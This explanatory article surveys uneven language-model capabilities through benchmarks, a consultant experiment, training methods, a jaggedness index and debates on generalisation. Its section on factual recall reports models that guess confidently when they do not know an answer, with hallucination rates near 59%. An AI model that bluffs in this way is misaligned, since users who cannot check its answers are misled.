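# The jagged capability frontier of language models: speed and low cost against weak generalisation and sample efficiency

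## What a jagged frontier is and how language models learn

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. They write software, answer questions and prove theorems, often much faster and more cheaply than a person could, but they make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. Researchers call the boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly a jagged frontier, because it is uneven and does not follow what people find hard. Many connect the unevenness with two weaknesses. Models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, and what they learn may not carry over to cases unlike the ones they trained on. There is still disagreement about how much either weakness matters when output is so fast and cheap.

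Two results from November 2026 show the contrast. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Alpöge found the 17-million-line proof with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a description of Claude working repeatedly over months under an expert's guidance.

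The same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong.

They do not get such things wrong every time. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the questions come in groups of four near-copies, and when Kelly and colleagues asked for a correct answer on four tries at each of the four, the chance of a clean run was only 73.7%. People working alone and without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the average score is nothing to be ashamed of. The odd part is where the errors fall. In the larger pool of questions from which the team chose its final set, people did worst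 on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, and did very well at counting objects, which is among the things models do worst. (The team kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so these scores trace the shape of the weakness and not how often an ordinary user will meet it.)

Language models fail almost completely at some visual puzzles. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) is a set of 85 puzzles that require scanning a picture or tracing a path through it. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. On counting regions, Fable 5 got none of five right and the people got all five. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

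### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these abilities, whereas abstract reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently.

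Language models do not fit the paradox neatly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) follows the history through GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. GPT-3 did well on complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples, but it was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which involves no perception or movement and which computers had always done best. The rule that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard was therefore no longer enough to predict where a model would fail, although the mugs and the region counting suggest that perception is still hard for machines, as Moravec observed.

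The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and eight co-authors. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, began writing about "jagged intelligence". Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. In one of Metz's examples, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The chatbots recommended walking, which would have left the car behind.

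The phrase has since become common in the industry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke in 2025 of "artificial jagged intelligence", and in November 2026 OpenAI published a report on how coding agents are speeding up its own research, titled *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

"Jagged" has two slightly different meanings here. Dell'Acqua and colleagues were writing about people who use a model. A task lies inside the frontier if the model's help makes them better at it, and outside if it makes them worse. Karpathy was writing about the model by itself, which is how most people now use the term. Both meanings use human performance as the standard. Morris and colleagues note that no single person is equally good at everything either, so they take the average of a population as the baseline. They call a model jagged only where its pattern of strengths departs from that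 baseline, and they propose a numerical index of the departure. A model that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would therefore not be jagged.

### The experiment with 758 consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. It first appeared as a working paper in 2023, and the full version was published in *Organization Science* in 2026. The experiment tested 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those who did not manage others. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 with videos and documents on writing good prompts.

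Separately, the researchers split the consultants at random between two kinds of work. One group of 385 had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to staff. The researchers had tried these tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and found that simple prompts produced useful output. The other group, of 373, got a business case. They had to use a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell the chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on a few details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet looked complete. GPT-4 came to the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material.

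| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks (inside the frontier)** | | | |
| Quality, graded from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case (outside the frontier)** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
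| Coherence of the argument, graded from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

With the two AI conditions combined, consultants using GPT-4 on the shoe tasks completed 12.2% more of the work and went 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher. Those in the lower half on the opening task gained more, but the upper half gained too. The advantage was larger when Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people trained in footwear design regrade all 18 questions, which suggests that the business students who did the original grading were not simply impressed by fluent prose.

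On the brand case, consultants with access to GPT-4 were correct less often than colleagues without AI, by 19 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", which is easy to misread. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer, and the case was of a sort that their firm uses in job interviews. Those trained in writing prompts did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the training, though that difference is only weakly significant.

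The last row of the table is perhaps the most troubling. Graders who did not know the right answer judged the arguments written with GPT-4 to be more coherent and persuasive, even when the arguments were wrong. A manager who reads one of these wrong recommendations therefore gets less warning than usual of the error.

The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail without guidance. The 19-point fall therefore measures the harm from relying on a model for one deliberately chosen task, not how often such tasks come up in an ordinary working week. The experiment also measured people and the model together, and part of the fall is due to people relying on the model too much. The experiment does show that two tasks in the same job can look about equally hard to a professional, while the same tool helps with one and harms the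 other.

The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. It is good evidence for the pattern, but frontier models have improved enormously since then, so it is not evidence of where the boundary is today. In April 2026, Metz reported that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had noticed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone.

### Three ways a model acquires a skill

Language models' capabilities are uneven partly because of how the models learn. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues the text it receives. GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. A model can acquire a skill in three ways, only two of which change its weights.

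**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program takes a passage, hides what comes next and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than words.) The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" or "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Suppose the original word was "deserved" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to make "deserved" more likely. If its probability rose to 0.21, the error would fall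 to about 1.56. The program repeats this process across an enormous collection of web pages, books and transcripts.

A language model learns whatever regularities help it predict text, including those about grammar, grades and fairness, without anyone explicitly teaching it about them. This gives it breadth. It is also one source of jaggedness, because people write about some parts of life much more fully than others. Metz notes that the internet records a great deal about the digital world and comparatively little about the physical one.

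In a later stage of training, **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, the model attempts problems whose results a program can check. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 5, which is 1. The model writes, say, eight attempts, and a checker compares the last line of each with 1. If two attempts pass, they score 1 and the other six score 0, for an average of 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program credits each attempt with its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the rest. It then adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model gets better at whole chains of reasoning, including ones that no human wrote down for it to copy.

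If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it has to be able to succeed occasionally before it can improve. The checker tests only the final number, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same +0.75 as a sound one.

The method also needs a program that can check the model's answers. Such a program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on code, but no comparable check exists for a poem or a philosophical argument. Karpathy has attributed jaggedness largely to this difference. For qualities that no program can check, developers have people compare several of a model's responses and train the model on their preferences. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this training, including its readiness to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests.

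**In-context learning** happens after training, while someone is using the model. Suppose a prompt explains that in an invented language the plural of "tama" is "tatama" and the plural of "rilo" is "ririlo", and then asks for the plural of "suno". A capable model answers "susuno" from these two examples, even though the language appears nowhere in its training text. Because the model's weights haven't changed, it can't apply the rule in a new conversation unless the prompt includes the examples again. GPT-3 attracted a lot of attention in 2020 for this ability.

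### Sample efficiency and generalisation

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples to reach the same level, such as 95% correct on new problems of a certain kind. Generalisation is how well a learner does on cases that differ from those it saw in training. The new cases can differ a little or a lot, so generalisation is a matter of degree.

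A program can be more sample-efficient than another and still generalise worse. Suppose two programs learn to add two-digit numbers from worked examples. Program A reaches 95% accuracy on unseen two-digit sums after 20 examples, while Program B needs 20,000 to reach the same accuracy. By this measure, A is a thousand times as sample-efficient. Suppose both then have to add 4,617 and 2,385. A has learned a procedure that works only for two columns, so it adds 17 and 85, ignores the other digits and returns 102. B has learned carrying from one column to the next as a general rule, so it returns the correct answer, 7,002.

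Weak generalisation and poor sample efficiency are related in practice, since a learner that finds the general rule early will not need many more examples. The remedies differ, though. B needs many examples, which is manageable for anyone with 20,000 of them and a cheap computer. More two-digit sums will not help A, which needs longer sums to practise on, so someone has to foresee that it will be given longer sums.

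Sample efficiency also depends on which training data is counted. The model that learned the invented plural did so from two examples, as quickly as any person, but only because it had already been pretrained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Including that text changes its sample efficiency from superb to terrible. A person learning the same plural also draws on years of experience with language, and it is not obvious how much of that to count.

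Generalisation is easier to test, because one can take a problem that a model solves and change it. The Yale Review reports an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, and the size of the five doesn't matter, but a solver that has learned to use every number in the question will subtract them and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this. Those models are old now, and the best current ones rarely make mistakes on simple text problems, but this kind of error has not entirely disappeared. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected in 2026, the question had been altered and the model solved the well-known version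 of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

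## Where models stand against people in late 2026

It is easy to find examples of a model failing at something simple, but harder to tell whether one model's abilities are more uneven than another's, or whether the unevenness is shrinking from year to year. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this unevenness. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and doing so shows fairly quickly where the measure is misleading.

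### The jaggedness index

A score out of 15 on one test and a percentage on another have no common scale, so the method first restates each score as a distance from the human average. Take the model's score on a task, x, subtract the average human score, μ, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people's results spread around their average. The result is a z-score:

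z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, and −1 puts it one below. On some tasks computers are so far ahead that a single z-score would swamp all the others. The method therefore clips each score at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where m is their average:

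J = √( Σ(z′ − m)² / N )

J is 0 if the model's distance from the human average is the same on every task. It rises as the model's scores vary more from task to task, up to a maximum of C.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example using two tests and two of Google's older models. One test is the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

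| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| **J** | | | | **1.50** | | **0.91** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the AIME is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, which would place it in roughly the top 3% of the people who take the competition. Its score on the puzzles is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02, or about the bottom 16%. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests but improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been weak. J therefore fell to 0.91, which makes the newer model smoother by this measure.

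Morris and colleagues chose the two tests only to illustrate the method, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If someone measured Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine mathematics tests and one set of visual puzzles, and it scored 1.99 on each mathematics test, its J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the model had not changed. This is a realistic worry, because researchers study some abilities far more than others. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the abilities they directly studied. Reasoning and the meaning of language each came up in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 abilities listed each came up in fewer than 2%. An index that draws on whatever tests already exist will probably give language and reasoning too much weight.

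J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from students who had already qualified for the competition, whereas the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. If ordinary adults got one AIME question right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would be 8.1, which the method clips to 3. Its J would then rise to 2.01, and Gemini 3 Pro's would rise to 1.26.

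J is also limited by the tests' maximum scores. A perfect AIME gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect set of puzzles gives 1.57, so a model that got everything right on both would have a J of only 0.47. A model that can barely answer all 15 AIME questions and one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis would both get 2.50, so the AIME score would not show the difference between them. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within two questions of a perfect AIME but had 59 percentage points left to gain on the puzzles, so almost any substantial improvement would have made its successor look smoother.

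J is therefore most useful for tracking successive models on the same tasks, against the same people, while scores are still well below the maximum. It also requires the average and spread of human scores on every test, and many tests of current models have neither. For now, the separate scores are more informative than any single number combining them.

### Mathematics, science and software

Mathematics is perhaps the clearest strength. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to a Chinese news report on the launch (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). The test can therefore measure almost no further progress.

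Models are also strong in natural science. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, ranked OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents and second on a set of hard physics problems. But progress from one version to the next can be uneven. The same report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), found that Astra was no better than the old version as a coding agent. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside it, got slightly worse at coding, mainly because its answers on one of the tests more often left out key facts.

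Language models are strong at software work overall, but their performance varies a lot within it. OpenAI measured how well agents do different parts of its own AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded on 79% of the checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model. An outsider would probably see all of this as ordinary work for an AI company and have no particular reason to expect such a large difference between the parts.

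Test scores may also differ from what users experience. Morris and colleagues distinguish benchmarked jaggedness from perceived jaggedness, and suggest that a large difference between the two is a sign either that people are having trouble using the model or that the tests don't resemble real work. GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and reports that most feedback has been negative. The model's scores in mathematics and physics would not reveal such a difficulty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's account is one commentator's reading of scattered opinions, so it deserves less weight than a controlled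 test.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, from Google, tests models on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues gave it to 18 models, and the top five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer each of four closely related questions correctly four times in a row, the average for those five fell to 86%.

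The stricter measure can make a small weakness look serious. The researchers ran every question six times and calculated the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, would all be correct. If a model gets five of the six right, that chance is only 33%, because 10 of the 15 ways to pick four tries include the wrong answer. The score for a group of four related questions is the product of their chances. A model that answers the other three questions perfectly therefore scores 33% for the group, even though 23 of its 24 answers, or 96%, were correct. This is how Claude Opus 5.5 could trail GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

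On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Usually only one of the four related questions caused trouble. In one group that tested spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same question. Models failed that question 78 times and the other three a combined 11 times. Reviewers had checked that all four posed the same problem, so models that lacked the ability should have failed the other three as well.

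Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people are any more consistent, because each person answered each question only once. If a person had a 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 answers, matching the human average on the original questions, and slips were independent, the chance of getting all 16 right would be about 21%. Human slips are surely not independent, and the true figure is probably higher, but 86% is not obviously below it. The choice of questions also favoured people. An earlier model had got each question wrong, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of four people had solved, from a larger set on which people scored 80.3%. The results are therefore weak evidence that the best models are less reliable than people on easy questions in general.

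They are much better evidence about which kinds of question are difficult. The table gives each model's single-try score, followed by its score on the stricter measure, first for all questions and then by type.

| | Single try | Strict, all questions | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
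| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna (a smaller model) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 52.2% | 9.2% | 21.3% |

People did best on the visual questions, at 84%, and worst on mathematics and symbols, at 76%. The models did the opposite, averaging 83% on the visual questions and 98% on mathematics and symbols with a single try. People and models did not answer identical sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale from 1 (both found the same categories hard) to −1 (the order was exactly reversed).

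Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Models repeatedly made mistakes when objects partly hid one another, such as keys bunched together on a ring. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the causes of the errors even though it was also one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

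Most current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and more effort helps far less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its strict score on mathematics and symbols fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the picture. This weakness may not last, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision, slightly better than it did on reasoning and language.

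### Knowing facts and knowing when not to guess

Language models can recall a huge range of facts, but some are poor at recognising when they don't know one. Artificial Analysis tests both with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. It records how many questions a model answers correctly and what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

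Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. But Artificial Analysis reported in November that Astra's hallucination rate was 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 55%.

Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 59% of the other 300 wrongly, and declines the rest. Of its 877 answers, 177, or about one in five, are wrong. A second model answers only 500 correctly but answers just 4% of the other 500 wrongly and declines the rest. Of its 520 answers, 20, or one in 26, are wrong. The first model answers more questions correctly, but someone who cannot check the answers may well be better off with the second.

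A composite score can hide this choice. In the October version of its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%. Astra came second in that index in November even though it guessed often.

Neither hallucination rate has a human baseline, and people also bluff when they don't know an answer. The rates are hard to compare with earlier rates because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

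### Planning about objects

The broadest recent attempt to compare different abilities also found that AI systems were strongest in factual knowledge and weakest in reasoning about objects. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated from 0 to 5 how much each question demanded various mental abilities, which the researchers combined into eight. They then gave the questions to six AI systems and used a statistical model to estimate each system's level of each ability from its right and wrong answers. They compare this to estimating how high an athlete can jump, where it helps to know the height of each bar and not just the share the athlete cleared.

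Each increase of 1 on the resulting scale means a system can handle demands about 2.7 times as great. Memory for facts had the highest average across the six systems, at 5.59, followed by social understanding at 4.08 and language at 4.02. Planning actions averaged 1.99, and instrumental reasoning, or working out how to use things to reach a goal, averaged 1.22. Object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, was lowest at 0.29. The pattern was similar in all six systems, although they came from two companies and differed a good deal in overall ability.

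The low estimates call for some caution. The systems correctly answered 57.3% of the questions that involved planning and 59.0% of those that involved memory for facts, so the large gap between the estimates for those two abilities comes mostly from the statistical model, which assumes that the weakest ability a question requires has a disproportionate effect on whether the answer is right. The evidence for a weakness with objects is stronger, since accuracy on those questions was only 45.8%, though this ability was also the hardest to separate statistically from the others. The study has no human baseline yet, and most of the systems were old or small, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 on planning, far ahead of the next best at 2.37, but objects remained among its weakest areas.

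Controlling a robot tests this more directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice sessions, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

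Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in the models' 90 combined attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Most adults would find loading dishes and laundry easier than adding on an abacus.

In Anthropic's robotics tests, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement. A low score on a robot test may therefore reflect the control method as much as the model's understanding of objects.

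The weakness is also shrinking quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers five robot benchmarks that the company has tracked since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems designed specifically to control robots. Playground notes, however, that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

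Models have made similar progress at controlling real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial by the robotics company XDOF in which models used a two-armed robot to attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

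## The view that models learn fundamentally worse than people

Some researchers think something basic is missing from the way models learn, because developers have to work on a model's weak spots more or less one at a time. A person who learns one thing well usually gets better at related things too. These researchers accept that a model's weak spots are simply the areas its developers have not worked on yet, as progress on individual tasks suggests. OpenAI's best model, for example, took two months to double its success rate at controlling a two-armed robot.

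Two of the fullest statements of this view come from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. They largely agree about the weakness but now expect quite different consequences.

### Two bugs and two students

Sutskever made his case in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview that Patel published in November 2025. He began by saying he found it confusing that models did well on very hard tests, yet affected the economy much less than their scores would suggest and still made strange mistakes in ordinary use. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that the bug is there, but its fix introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model agrees again and brings back the first, and it can keep alternating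 between the two.

Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other concerns the choice of training data. Companies pretrain on all the text they can get, but someone has to design each set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Sutskever suspects that researchers who want a new model to score well on release take ideas for these tasks from the tests, probably without meaning to.

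Sutskever's explanation of the puzzle requires both that training is aimed at the tests and that what a model learns from one kind of task carries over poorly to others. A student who works through past exam papers usually learns some of the subject. If models did the same, practice inspired by programming tests would make them good programmers in general.

Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Models are like the first student, he said, but more so, because companies collect every past competition problem and then generate variations.

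The extra 9,900 hours of practice probably didn't make the first student a worse programmer, but they make that student's results less informative. Doing well after 100 hours suggests a talent that will be useful elsewhere, whereas doing well after 10,000 may only reflect the practice. A high test score is weaker evidence of a model's general ability for the same reason. When Patel asked what the second student had before starting to practise, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, which does not explain what the quality is.

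Patel asked whether pretraining might correspond to a person's childhood, or to evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity to both, but thought pretraining had no real human equivalent. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and would not make the same mistakes.

### The missing value function

Sutskever thinks that people also have a better way of telling how they are doing. A *value function* estimates how well an attempt is going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which lacks one, a model may take thousands of steps to reach an answer, and the training program then applies one score to all of them. If the model takes a wrong turn at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step attempt at a proof, it learns nothing until the attempt fails, and the penalty then falls equally on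 every step, including the 999 good ones at the start. A value function could show by step 2,000 that the approach was hopeless, and training could then discourage the choice made at step 1,000. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this function in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. A teenager learning to drive also senses immediately how badly it is going, without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, and can be ready to drive after about ten hours. These are examples from memory, not experiments, and they don't show whether a model could learn the same sense from pretraining, though Sutskever said it might.

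His fundamental point is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". The value function is less basic to his argument, because he said that anything a model can do with one it can also do without one, only more slowly.

### Skills that evolution did not prepare people for

One reply is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution has already supplied much of the learning. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving. He remembers being excited about cars at five, and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

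Sutskever responds by looking at skills too recent for evolution to have shaped. People may have inherited a head start in skills that helped their ancestors for many millions of years. But they also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and neither existed until recently. An inherited head start in those subjects is therefore unlikely, and people's success suggests that they "might have just better machine learning, period". Sutskever grants that models are better than the average person at mathematics and programming, but he claims that people are better at *learning* them.

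This is probably his strongest argument, although it does not rule out evolution as part of the explanation. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and presumably kept the versions that human minds could learn, so an inherited ability to handle space, language or plans might help people learn both. The argument does make it hard to explain human learning as a set of separate instincts, one for each skill.

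Patel added that people are easier to teach. A senior researcher can show a junior one some code and talk through how to approach a problem, and the junior picks up a way of thinking without a series of scored exercises. Sutskever would make the ability to learn the goal of the field. He said a person is not an "AGI", meaning a system that can already do every job, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns on the job instead. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a doctor or a programmer.

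Sutskever thinks this is possible because people do it, but he declined to say how. He said one possible obstacle is that biological neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and is pursuing a different technical approach from its competitors.

### Patel's claim that progress comes from data

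In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks they have improved mainly because companies have given them more and better data, covering more skills.

Patel regards reinforcement learning as another way of producing data. A company uses computing power to generate many attempts at a task, and a program picks out the successful ones. Training then makes the model more likely to produce similar text, much as pretraining makes it more likely to produce the next word of a web page. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies first pay experts to demonstrate the skill.

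According to Patel, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, draw up marking criteria and explain their reasoning. Recruiters advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gives a similar account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describing how developers build simulated environments so that a model can practise something as narrow as using a web browser. He still expects this piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

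Part of Patel's evidence is that models whose weights anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers but cannot copy its training methods that way, so data must matter most. This is fairly weak evidence, since methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs.

Patel later tested part of the claim with Jerry Han, a college student. They planned to train models on recent data using the best methods of each year since 2019, and then on each year's data using the best current methods. Their report, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), attributes most of the gains in pretraining to data. They note that larger experiments might show a different balance between data and methods, and that they did not test reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains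 of the past two years.

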